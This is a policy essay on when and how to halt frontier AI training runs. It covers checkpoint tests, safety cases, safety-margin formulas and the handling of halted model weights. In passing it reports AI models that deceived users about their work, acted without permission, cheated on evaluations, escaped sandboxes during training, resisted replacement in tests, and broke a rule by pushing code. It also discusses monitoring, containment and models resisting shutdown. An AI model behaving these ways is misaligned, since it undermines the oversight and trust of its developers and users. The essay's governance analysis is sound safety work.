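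No public body sets these intervals today. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), observes that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. The institute wants to help write best practice that could later become formal standards, but says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

### Comparing a model in pretraining with an earlier one

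Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a rule that could pause a training run before anyone had tested the model for a dangerous capability. The rule applied when Anthropic already had a model that needed stronger security but had not yet put that security in place. Until then, Anthropic would not train another model with comparable or greater capabilities. Staff would compare the new model with the earlier one during pretraining, and if its capabilities were comparable, they would pause training until the stronger security was ready and sufficient.

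Suppose A's previous model needed such safeguards, A has not finished building them, and pretraining that model took 4 × 10^26 FLOP. A's new methods need only three-quarters as many operations for the same result, so the new run matches the previous model at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, on day 30. A would stop then, a month before its testers found the named capability.

Loss is a better measure here than in comparisons between companies, because A can test both models on the same text with the same tokenizer. If staff compare the raw day-30 checkpoint with the finished earlier product, the checkpoint will look much weaker, and they may conclude that it needs weeks more training. They should instead compare it with the earlier model's base version, or give both models the same post-training.

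The rule errs on the side of caution when the earlier model learned its dangerous skill through reinforcement learning, because a new base model that matches the old one does not have the skill yet, although A could probably add it quickly with the same method. The rule is too lenient if A keeps a weaker base model and does more reinforcement learning, since the gap between GPT-4o and o3 shows how much reinforcement learning can add without changing the loss. The rule also depends on someone having already found a dangerous model, so it cannot catch a capability that appears for the first time.

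Comparing a model with its predecessor can reveal worse behaviour as well as greater ability. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more inclined to push ahead with a task without the user's permission. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. This suggests that the company blamed the training after pretraining, in which case tests during pretraining would probably have missed the problem.

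### Saturated tests and weak signals

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. If A's checkpoints from days 42, 49 and 56 all score 98% on a screening quiz, the scores cannot show whether anything changed in between. The quiz also doesn't screen out any checkpoints, so every one goes on to a full test, which takes four weeks.

Once every model scores highly on a test, the test can no longer support a conclusion that a model is safe or that it is dangerous, according to an argument by Luca Righetti that Scholefield and colleagues summarise. A low score on a biology test is good evidence of safety, because a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to help a novice make a weapon. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because a model that answers the questions well may still be unable to guide someone through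 the practical work.

Righetti proposes designing tests that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could build a bioweapon with a model's help. Such a trial would give much stronger grounds for a halt, but recruiting participants and carrying it out could easily take longer than a 90-day training run. A could hold the trial on its previous model and use the comparison rule for the new one, so that a bad result would already be known when the new model caught up with the previous one.

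More often, A's staff will have to decide on weaker evidence. Suppose that each weekly screen has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 13 tests, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95^13 ≈ 49%.

If A froze the run after every positive screen, false alarms would stop about half its runs. Repeating a positive screen the next day with fresh questions would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.25% for each checkpoint and about 3% for the whole run. Both figures assume that errors are independent, which is probably false because successive checkpoints are similar and a badly written question can mislead testers twice.

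Alaga and Schuett call defining a failed test one of the most important and most difficult parts of their scheme. They want a very high threshold because a pause is so intrusive, but they also want to avoid missing a dangerous model. A two-level rule may ease this conflict. A repeated positive screen would justify a short freeze, and only a failed full test would justify a long halt.

Companies have acted on inconclusive evidence before. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It still released the model, which is a much easier decision than stopping a run. OpenAI did stop some training in the summer of 2026 while it was unsure whether Astra was Critical, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that this followed the Hugging Face attack as well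 as the early evidence about Astra. On day 60, A's manager has no such incident to cite, has spent $288 million with 30 days to go, and may be looking at a two-point rise on a noisy test.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. The people responsible for the schedule and the budget therefore decide before the board does. A halt rule could instead start the freeze automatically after a positive test and require leaders to give the administrators written reasons for lifting it.

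### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed going further than scheduled tests by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is still writing a framework for it.

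If the rule relies on checkpoint tests, A keeps training unless a test is positive, but if it relies on safety cases, A stops unless it can make a convincing argument that continuing is safe. Under a safety-case rule, unclear or missing evidence, such as a saturated test or one that A never ran, would therefore count against the run.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes what OpenAI wants developers to do during reinforcement learning:

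- Avoid rewarding a model for cheating. Agents and people would both check the training data, and the graders that score the model's work would penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. The graders would not see the model's chain of thought, so training would not teach it to hide its intentions there.
- Contain the model. Developers would use checkpoints from the run itself to attack the sandboxes and the services around them, after a safety analysis, and close any gaps they found.
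- Monitor the model live, with alerts that reach someone on call and can pause the run automatically. Developers would store transcripts of the agents' actions in a form that nobody can edit afterwards.

Developers would also track whether a model detects that it is being tested, and set thresholds for halting a single training run on that basis. These thresholds would be unusually useful, because a model that detects testing can make every other result unreliable.

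The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not pretraining or deployment. For A, they would apply to the post-training of the day-60 checkpoint and to the coding agent, while the 90-day run could continue without a safety case. The scope may be this narrow because OpenAI's agents escaped while they were practising or being evaluated. A drafter concerned about abilities that appear in pretraining would have to extend the requirement.

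AISI thought that a safety case could rest on tests of a model's capabilities while models lacked the abilities needed for the worst outcomes. Stelling and colleagues describe the arguments that remain once models have those abilities. A developer can argue that its safeguards would prevent harm even if the model attempted it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. After day 60, A can no longer argue that its model lacks the capability. It would have to show that its sandboxes and monitors work or that the model can be trusted, and both are harder to prove.

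Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes demand safety cases showing that risk is below a stated number. They point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which set a goal of keeping each reactor's yearly chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000. Engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. Nobody has comparable failure rates for a model's behaviour, and OpenAI concedes that new complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

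Westover also warns that safety cases could discourage testing. If a bad result can block a model, a company has less reason to run it on cyber evaluations where it might misbehave, and everyone else may get a false sense of security. Fixed test points would limit this, because the company would have to explain a missing test. Mowshowitz is more favourable to OpenAI's plan. He doubts that it would be enough, but thinks that full implementation would put the industry far ahead of where it stood in September.

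Outsiders have begun to examine how OpenAI applies these ideas. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The assessors receive checkpoints, training data and access to researchers where their work needs them. Apollo will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, and whether OpenAI could detect this in the models' reasoning. Goodfire's work includes monitoring training runs from inside the model. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential evidence from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but has doubts about their access. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, which is longer than A's entire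 90-day run. Its reports can therefore improve how OpenAI tests later models, but will probably come too late to stop one already in training.

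## Setting the safety margin below the dangerous level

An assessment that arrives after a training run has ended cannot change that run. Late assessments do less harm if the rule halts training below the level that experts judge dangerous, because the developer then has room to overshoot the limit before reaching that level. This gap is the safety margin. If it is too narrow, the developer has a dangerous model before anyone orders a halt, but if it is too wide, the rule stops models that would have been useful and harmless, and governments may lose patience with it.

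### Why a halt at the dangerous level comes too late

Stelling and colleagues, who scored company policies, object to a commitment to halt development only after a model has passed what OpenAI calls the Critical threshold. By then, the developer already has the model that the policy is meant to prevent. The developer may also not foresee crossing the threshold, since developers often learn what a new model can do only after building it, as PYMNTS notes in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

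The criticism is from December 2025, so it concerns an older version of the policy. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the policy, much of which dated from 2023, and said it was adding safeguards earlier in development, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

With Astra, OpenAI also moved sooner than a strict reading of its policy required. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems on its own, or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. When OpenAI stopped the less secure Astra work on 7 August, it was still testing the model and could say only that it "cannot rule out" that level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had taken the same approach to biology in 2025. OpenAI confirmed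 the classification on 1 September, so a rule that waited for confirmation would have let the less secure work continue for another 25 days. Acting on doubt gave OpenAI a safety margin, but its size depended on how unsure the staff were, and a company with worse tests and more confident staff would have had none.

Training a model past the dangerous level is hard to undo. According to *The Closing Window*, a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but needs only a few to run, so once a dangerous model exists, governments have to watch every small cluster that could hold a copy. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) conclude that a halt has to come before anyone trains such a system. *The Closing Window* also counts a model as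 dangerous if somebody could modify it to cause catastrophic harm or if it could substantially help to build a harmful successor. By that definition, the dangerous level is below that of the first model that could do the damage unaided.

Nobody knows exactly where the dangerous level is. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog, when the driver knows only that the edge gets closer every second, and infers that it is better to brake now or soon. This is a good argument for stopping early, but a drafter cannot use it to work out how early.

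Company policies give little help in setting the margin. Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. But a margin must be measured from a fixed point, and all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many use words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. An earlier Anthropic policy let the company deploy or store a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from its thresholds, without specifying a distance.

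### A margin in effective compute

Drafters can put a rough number on the distance in effective compute:

M = s × G^L × u

- M is the margin, the factor by which the trigger sits below the dangerous level.
- s is the step between tests, the factor by which effective compute grows from one test to the next.
- G is the factor by which effective compute at the frontier grows in a year.
- L is the time in years from the test that finds something to the moment the chips stop. It leaves out the wait for the next test, which s already covers.
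- u is the gain from better elicitation. If u is 5, a model that somebody uses well can do what would otherwise take five times as much effective compute.

The formula describes the worst case. A model tests just below the trigger, and its developer keeps training until the next test, by which time effective compute is s times higher. Training continues for L more years while people confirm the result, report it and order the halt, and effective compute grows by a further factor of G^L. Someone then finds a better way to use the model, and it performs like one trained with u times as much effective compute. To keep the model from exceeding the dangerous level, the trigger has to be M = s × G^L × u times below it.

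The inputs below are illustrative. A step of 4 is the one in Anthropic's first policy. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute behind frontier language models grew about fivefold a year, and Scher and colleagues use a figure of threefold a year for better algorithms, so G is 5 × 3 = 15. A lag of two months is a guess that falls between the nine days that OpenAI's Hugging Face attack took to come to light and the 84 days of its Medicare breach. The gain of 5 comes from Davidson and colleagues' finding that most post-training enhancements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Then

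M = 4 × 15^(2/12) × 5 = 4 × 1.57 × 5 ≈ 31.

Suppose experts judge a model trained with 10^28 FLOP, using A's methods, to be dangerous. The trigger should then be set at about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which A's run reaches on day 32. A developer whose model barely passes a test at that point tests it again at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The two-month lag brings the total to 2 × 10^27 FLOP, and better elicitation makes the model perform like one trained with 10^28 FLOP.

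At 15-fold growth a year, a 31-fold margin equals about 15 months of progress. The table shows how the result changes with the testing steps that three companies initially adopted.

| Step between tests | Whose early policy used it | Margin | Progress at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | OpenAI | About 16-fold | 12 months |
| 4 | Anthropic | About 31-fold | 15 months |
| 6 | Google DeepMind | About 47-fold | 17 months |

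Testing and elicitation make up most of the margin. Cutting the lag from two months to one lowers M only from 31 to 25. If testers could capture half of the elicitation gain themselves, so that u fell to 2.5, M would be 16. Weekly tests lower M the most, to about 9, because compute grows by a factor of only 1.14 between day 49 and day 56 of A's run. A developer can therefore justify a narrower margin by testing more often.

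### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is uncertainty about the dangerous level, which the formula treats as known. If the experts' estimate of 10^28 FLOP is ten times too high, a 31-fold margin is really about threefold, and A could pass the true level before the halt took effect.

Compute also grows differently within a single run than across the industry. A's compute triples between day 30 and day 90, so a two-month lag starting on day 30 would multiply it by 3, not by the formula's 1.57. From day 60 to the end of the run, it grows by a factor of only 1.5, close to the formula's figure. A lag therefore multiplies compute the most early in a run, when the model is weakest.

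Elicitation could provide much more than a fivefold gain, because that figure describes one enhancement and a thief or a customer could combine several. If two fivefold gains multiplied fully, M would be about 157. Long reinforcement learning can add still more, as the difference between GPT-4o and o3 suggests.

G may also be rising, as the faster fall in OpenAI's loss suggests. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company attributes the faster fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation. If a year's progress now takes six months, G is 15² = 225 and M rises to 49. Sudden jumps are harder to cover. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A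 similar discovery shortly after a clean test would shrink a 31-fold margin to a little over fourfold.

The formula errs towards caution because it assumes that all the worst cases happen at once. If a capability is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests, measured in doublings, the typical overshoot from a fourfold step is a factor of 2, and a typical halt would use up only a 16-fold margin. A drafter willing to accept some chance of overshooting could choose a margin between 16-fold and the formula's worst-case figure.

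### A fixed FLOP limit loses its margin

A limit stated in raw FLOP loses its margin as methods improve, for the same reason that a compute line for similar runs has to keep falling:

margin after t years = M ÷ g^t

where g is the yearly gain from better algorithms. The margin is gone after ln M ÷ ln g years. *The Closing Window* gives published estimates of g from 3 to 60.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Left of a 31-fold margin after one year | Time until none is left |
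|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | About 10-fold | 3.1 years |
| 6-fold | About 5-fold | 1.9 years |
| 16-fold | About 2-fold | 1.2 years |
| 60-fold | None | 10 months |

The estimates differ so much largely because they measure different things. The lowest comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who tracked how much computation a model needed to reach a fixed level of text prediction. That measure covers pretraining, but Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's loss curve as showing that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. An estimate based on what finished models can do includes those gains and comes out higher. Estimates also depend on whose progress they describe. Followers can copy a leader's methods and outputs, so the computation needed to reach an old level falls faster than the computation needed to reach a new one.

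The higher estimates are probably the relevant ones for a safety margin, because a halt has to keep followers as well as leaders below the dangerous level, and has to account for gains from post-training as well as pretraining. The highest figure may still overstate the danger, since matching a rival's benchmark scores is easier than matching everything its model can do.

A limit that officials revise only occasionally needs a wider margin from the start. To have a 31-fold margin left after a year of threefold progress, they must start with a 94-fold margin. If progress were 16-fold a year, they would need about 500-fold, or about 50-fold if they revised the limit every two months.

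*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel regularly revise the limit. The panel would run a broad set of capability tests and lower the limit whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best had needed. The panel would not have to predict g, but the limit would fall only after someone had shown that a better method works, so a developer that kept its results private could get ahead of the panel.

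### The buffer in the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues say their proposed ban on training above 10^24 FLOP leaves "some breathing room and a buffer against algorithmic progress", but they don't specify the buffer's size. They chose a limit slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They argue for caution because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and setting the limit too high would do enormous harm.

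If danger begins at about 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the methods of August 2025, a ban at 10^24 FLOP leaves a margin of roughly 31-fold. Developers had already trained models above 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the draft would let people go on using them, so the buffer was probably wider than that at the time. Sixteen months have passed since then. If methods have improved threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP today is equivalent to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP with the methods of August 2025, which uses up little of the buffer. If they have improved 16-fold a year, it is equivalent to about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which could use up most of it.

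The draft would therefore supplement the buffer by restricting research into better algorithms. Runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and the agency would test models from those runs partly to learn whether methods were improving despite the restrictions. If they were, its director-general could immediately lower the limit for 30 days. Keeping the lower limit after that would require the consent of both the United States and China, the first members of the council that governs the agreement. Either could restore the higher limit by refusing, and the government whose developers had found the better method would have the most reason to refuse.

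### When the measurement is uncertain

The margin described so far depends on testers being able to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and got 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. The lowest figure must come from counting those runs as failures and the highest from counting them as successes, while the middle one presumably leaves them out. METR said the results were not robust.

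Eleven hours is a day and a half of human work, and 270 hours is nearly seven weeks. If the horizon doubles every four months, which is close to several estimates made in 2026, the gap between 11 and 270 hours amounts to about 18 months of progress, more than the whole 15-month margin in the worked example. A drafter who tried to cover the error by widening the margin would need to set the halt almost three years ahead of the dangerous level, at about one two-thousandth of that level's effective compute. No government is likely to accept that, so it is better to improve the measurement.

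How to count a task the model cheated on depends on what the trigger is for. If the trigger is meant to measure honest work, such as how much research a model can do for its developer, a cheated task probably shouldn't count. If it is meant to measure hacking or escaping control, the cheating may be the best evidence in the test, because a model that gets around the scorer has shown some of the relevant skill. Al Ramiah and colleagues want "a substantial safety margin" until the science of evaluation improves, but they have in mind broad tests of general ability, where errors should partly cancel out. An error in how testers treat cheating would shift the results of every task in the same direction.

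### What wide and narrow margins cost

At 15-fold annual growth, each doubling of the margin brings the halt forward by about three months. Customers, scientists and the developer lose whatever better models would have given them in that time. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan forgoes beneficial AI, gives up the American lead, and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. They would reduce the loss by exempting activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and would let some of these exceed the limit under supervision.

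OpenAI's experience shows that even short pauses put a developer at a disadvantage. In its November statement, it said its 11-day September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and Help Net Security reports that meeting the company's stricter security standards caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. No figures are public for either claim, and OpenAI has reason to stress what it lost by acting alone because it is asking for shared rules.

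A wide margin also makes every halt look like a false alarm. By design, the model that triggers the halt isn't dangerous yet, so officials would have to defend stopping it when nothing had gone wrong. After a second or third such halt, C's government might reasonably suspect that the rule existed to hold C back. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for limits below what countries already have. But Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which shows the risk of such limits.

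On the other hand, a wide margin gives everyone else more time if a country does leave. In the earlier example, 10^28 FLOP is dangerous and better elicitation is worth a factor of 5, so a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP is enough to be dangerous. A developer that stopped at 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP and resumes in defiance of the rule, at A's speed of 10^25 FLOP a day, needs 168 more days to reach that level. One that stopped at 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP needs about 40. More chips or better methods would shorten both periods.

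Suppose that widening the margin from 16-fold to 31-fold delays progress by three months at a cost of $150 billion, and that a catastrophe would cost $15 trillion. Both dollar figures are invented. The wider margin pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by more than one percentage point. People disagree about margins largely because they disagree about how bad an overshoot would be. Someone who thinks the catastrophe could include human extinction will accept a much smaller reduction, while someone who expects the dangerous capability to be manageable will want a narrow margin or none.

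Lifland and colleagues argue that delay is most valuable at high capability levels. This also favours a narrow margin, because a halt set 15 months early would use the delay while models are weaker. The argument assumes that the halt will work. If detection is poor, a halt planned for the more valuable month may come too late.

### The EU Code's margin clause

The EU's Code of Practice is one of the few documents in force that mentions a safety margin. Signatories must set criteria for when a serious risk is acceptable and apply them with a margin appropriate to the risk. The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, the chance that testers missed some of what the model can do, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and people getting around the safeguards.

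Two of these have terms in the formula, G^L for later gains and u for weak elicitation. Including the accuracy of past assessments would add errors like those in METR's readings. The formula leaves out failing safeguards because it assumes that any model above the dangerous level does harm. A company that relies on its safeguards needs a second margin in case they work less well than expected.

The clause gives no number, so one signatory could choose a twofold margin and another a fiftyfold one. It also concerns whether a risk is acceptable, which depends on safeguards as well as capability, so a company with strong safeguards could satisfy it without halting anything. Still, a company that has to explain its allowance for weak elicitation must first estimate how large that allowance should be, and few companies have published such an estimate.

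The Code also asks companies to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and to estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far. Defining a tier before a model reaches it lets the company prepare for it.

### A warning level and a stop level

A single trigger must be set far enough below the dangerous level to cover the whole margin, including the part that comes from infrequent tests and slow reporting. Adding an earlier warning level can reduce the margin needed at the stop level. At the warning level, training continues, but testing becomes frequent, testers put full effort into elicitation, and the authority gets results as they arrive. The run freezes when it reaches the stop level.

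The warning makes a narrower stop margin possible. Suppose that after the warning A tests weekly, so that the step is at most 1.14, and that everyone involved is already prepared, so that a halt takes two weeks instead of two months. The stop level then needs a margin of

1.14 × 15^(14/365) × 5 ≈ 6.3.

Before the warning, the old fourfold step and two-month lag still apply, so the warning level has to be a further 4 × 1.57 ≈ 6.3 times lower, which puts it about 40 times below the dangerous level.

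| Design | Level | Below the dangerous level | Compute, if 10^28 FLOP is dangerous | When A's 90-day run reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Stop | 31-fold | 3.2 × 10^26 | Day 32 |
| Two levels | Warning | 40-fold | 2.5 × 10^26 | Day 25 |
| Two levels | Stop | 6-fold | 1.6 × 10^27 | Never |

With a single halt level, A stops on day 32. Adding a warning level lets A finish its run under close supervision, and the halt would come about seven months later in the industry's progress. However, closer testing would start a month earlier than the single halt would have, and there would be less time to respond to a government that leaves the agreement. The design also fails if the warning doesn't shorten the lag in practice. If the lag stayed at two months, the stop level would need a ninefold margin, but A's supervisors would be relying on a sixfold one. The authority should therefore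 rehearse the halt soon after the warning and widen the margin if the chips take longer than two weeks to stop.

In Altman and Brockman's proposal for OpenAI, by contrast, every threshold triggers a halt, and passing the first would depend on whether people can still monitor the model. They accept that interpreting such standards will require judgement. A warning level before each threshold could help, because a developer that waited until the threshold to start work on its safeguards would face a long halt.

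The first threshold may already be too close to leave a comfortable margin. Pachocki expects new abilities once loss falls 0.06 below that of the model behind OpenAI's mathematical results. That drop takes under five months at the rate METR's researchers fitted to the period after February 2026, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate.

Two levels also allow different standards of proof. Suppose a rule sets its warning at a time horizon of 40 hours and its stop at 160. Of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11 hours would trigger no action, 71 hours a warning, and more than 270 hours a halt. At the warning level, administrators can act on the highest credible estimate, because the weekly tests a warning triggers cost a tiny fraction of what the run does. At the stop level, a mistake in either direction has serious consequences. The rule could freeze the run based on the highest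 estimate and give the developer two weeks to show that a lower one is right. This is close to the standard OpenAI applied to Astra when it acted on what it could not rule out.

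## Deciding what may be done with the model that set off the halt

Freezing A's run on day 60 stops the model from getting stronger, but A still has the checkpoint that failed the test, the daily checkpoints since the last clean test on day 40, the copies that testers post-trained, and the coding agent. D has a product trained on the day-40 model's answers. Drafters have six broad options for what the owners may do with these models.

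| Option | Risk of theft | Risk in use | Scientific value | Loss to the owner | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the weights | None, if no copy survives | None | Very low; only records remain | Total, about $288 million of chip time for A | Very hard |
| Seal them under outside control | Low | None while sealed | Available later | High but reversible | Fairly easy for the sealed copy, hard for any others |
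| Allow only safety research | Low to moderate | Low, if researchers are isolated | High | High | Hard; someone must judge what counts as safety research |
| Allow limited internal or government use | Moderate | Moderate to high | Moderate | Moderate | Hard without usage logs |
| Release a restricted version | Moderate | Moderate; some users will get round the limits | Moderate | Low | Easiest; outsiders can try the product |
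| Use it as the base for further training | Moderate | High; the next model may be stronger | High | Lowest | Hard |

These ratings are judgements based on the assumption that the weights are on well-protected machines. Every risk is higher if the model is already past the dangerous level than if it is only close to it.

### Why deletion does not end the danger

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *The Closing Window* that governments should avoid having to make this choice. While no dangerous model exists, inspectors need to watch only the sites big enough for a frontier training run, and everyone can keep using existing models. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors must also watch how people use models, because running one takes so few chips. If a model runs on eight chips, one cluster like A's could host 12,500 copies.

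Inspectors could look for forbidden work on those chips, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or they could verify that the chips run only approved models. Either way, governments would first have to monitor even small clusters, which they could have left alone under a limit on training. Barnett concludes that not training the model in the first place would cost far less. He gives no figures, and his comparison covers the cost of enforcement but not the benefits people lose by never having the model.

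Deleting the model doesn't restore the earlier position, because the developer cannot prove that it deleted every copy. The weights of the largest openly available models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and would cross a ten-gigabit network link in

(10^12 bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. Training also spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves checkpoints along the way. Tamper-proof logs would help but would not settle the question, since someone might recover the weights from physical signals that the chips give off. Barnett adds that the developer would find this much easier than an outside thief. A could delete everything honestly, and C's government would still have no way to confirm it.

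Barnett therefore thinks that if a developer creates a dangerous model, the authorities should at least monitor what that developer runs and watch for stolen weights. Even these measures could fail if the weights had left the developer before monitoring started. If the developer had shared them with a few organisations, the authorities might stop them from spreading further, but would struggle to verify that nobody had made another copy. A model that could copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown would be worse still. Barnett cites a RAND report on last resorts such as electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the internet, and doubts that even these would be sure to work.

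By day 60 it is too late for A to avoid training the model, so Barnett's main conclusion is in effect an argument for a wide safety margin. With such a margin, A's checkpoint should still be some way below the dangerous level. But by Barnett's definition, the checkpoint already counts as dangerous if a few weeks of reinforcement learning would make it dangerous. The administrators need an early opinion from testers on whether it would, because that determines whether they have to worry only about A's machines or about every small cluster that could hold a copy.

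If rivals must assume that a copy survives, deletion doesn't spare anyone the monitoring. It does make theft less likely. Suppose that each place holding a copy has a 2% chance a year of losing it to a thief. With ten such places, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%,

compared with 2% for a single place. Most of the gain comes from deleting the surplus copies, and A can do that while keeping one for research.

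### Deletion orders and promises to preserve

American regulators have ordered companies to destroy models before. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo app company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without proper consent. Everalbum had to delete the data and the models and algorithms it had built with it, and confirm this in a sworn statement. A year later WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built from information that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the commission went further and required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete algorithms built from its facial recognition images and to tell third parties to do the same.

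These orders show that a regulator can require the deletion of models built from forbidden material, including copies held by other companies. They are a weaker precedent for checking that the models have been deleted. The commission wanted to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have had, so a stray copy on an old laptop would have done little harm, and a sworn statement was enough. The orders also followed alleged breaches of the law. A has broken no law by meeting a trigger, so a regulator would need a new statute to make A delete anything.

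Anthropic's policy once called for deleting a model's weights if the model needed stronger security than the company could provide, even with temporary measures. This rule was in the October 2024 version, and Anthropic expected such cases to be rare.

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserve the weights of every model it releases or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to keep older models available for research and possibly for users who valued them, and it thought that the models' welfare might matter. It also had a safety reason, because some Claude models had misbehaved to avoid being replaced in tests with fictional scenarios. If a model can act on a preference not to be replaced, a rule that deletes any model that fails a test could encourage it to hide what it can do.

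The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 repeats the promise but makes an exception for extreme cases such as a legal requirement, so a law requiring deletion would override the promise. If A had made the same promise, it would not cover the day-60 checkpoint, because A has neither released that model nor put it to significant use. The promise might cover the coding agent if A's engineers rely on it.

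Deletion and preservation conflict less than they seem. Anthropic's deletion rule applied to weights the company could not protect, and A can preserve a model without keeping it on the machines its staff use every day. If someone else can store the weights securely, A can seal them there, which costs little and can be undone. Deletion makes sense when nobody can store them securely enough, because theft is as irreversible as deletion.

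### Research on the model, and who should hold it

Alaga and Schuett's scheme requires the developer to find out why its model failed. For much of that work, researchers have to run the model to learn whether the capability came from pretraining or from a particular set of exercises, whether safeguards hold against it, and whether a better harness reveals more. They can also use the model to develop a test for B and C. Amodei argues more broadly in his November essay that AI systems "pointed in the right direction" are likely to be among the best defences against careless or malicious AI.

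Investigators can do some of their work from records alone, as OpenAI did when it traced the growth of cheating before the Hugging Face attack. A rule should therefore require A to keep its logs, transcripts and training data even if it has to delete the weights. The records need protection too, since a detailed account of how A produced the capability could help someone else reproduce it.

Research does create risks of its own. Testers strengthen a dangerous skill to find its limits, and a model that can hack may attack the sandbox it runs in. The category of safety research is also easy to stretch. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work under its 14-day waiting period. The blogger runs coding agents under a file of written rules, and one agent twice pushed code to a remote server despite a rule against it. Whoever holds the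 halted model should therefore build the limits into the machines that run it instead of relying on instructions to staff.

A is the most practical holder because it already has the weights, suitable chips and people who understand the model, and moving the model to a new site would create another copy to protect. But A also has the most to gain from using the model secretly, and the best chance of copying it without anyone noticing. A national AI safety institute has no product to sell, but may lack the chips or the security to run a frontier model. Its government may also want the capability. If A's model is unusually good at breaking into computers, an intelligence agency would have an obvious use for it, and C's government would reasonably suspect that the halt had given its rival a weapon.

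An independent evaluator such as METR would be less suspect, but it would become a target for any intelligence agency that wanted the weights. An international site would suit C best, but no existing one could take the weights.

The most workable answer may be to let A keep the weights but share control over their use. The weights would stay in A's building, encrypted and on a cluster without outside connections. Decrypting them would take two of three keys, with A, the national institute and an independent evaluator each holding one, so neither A nor the government could run the model alone. Researchers would send questions and experiments to the model without ever receiving the weights. METR and Redwood accepted similar conditions during their stay at OpenAI. Split keys protect only the stored copy, because the chips have to hold the decrypted weights whenever the model runs, so someone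 other than A would have to watch the cluster during those sessions.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did with models they held back

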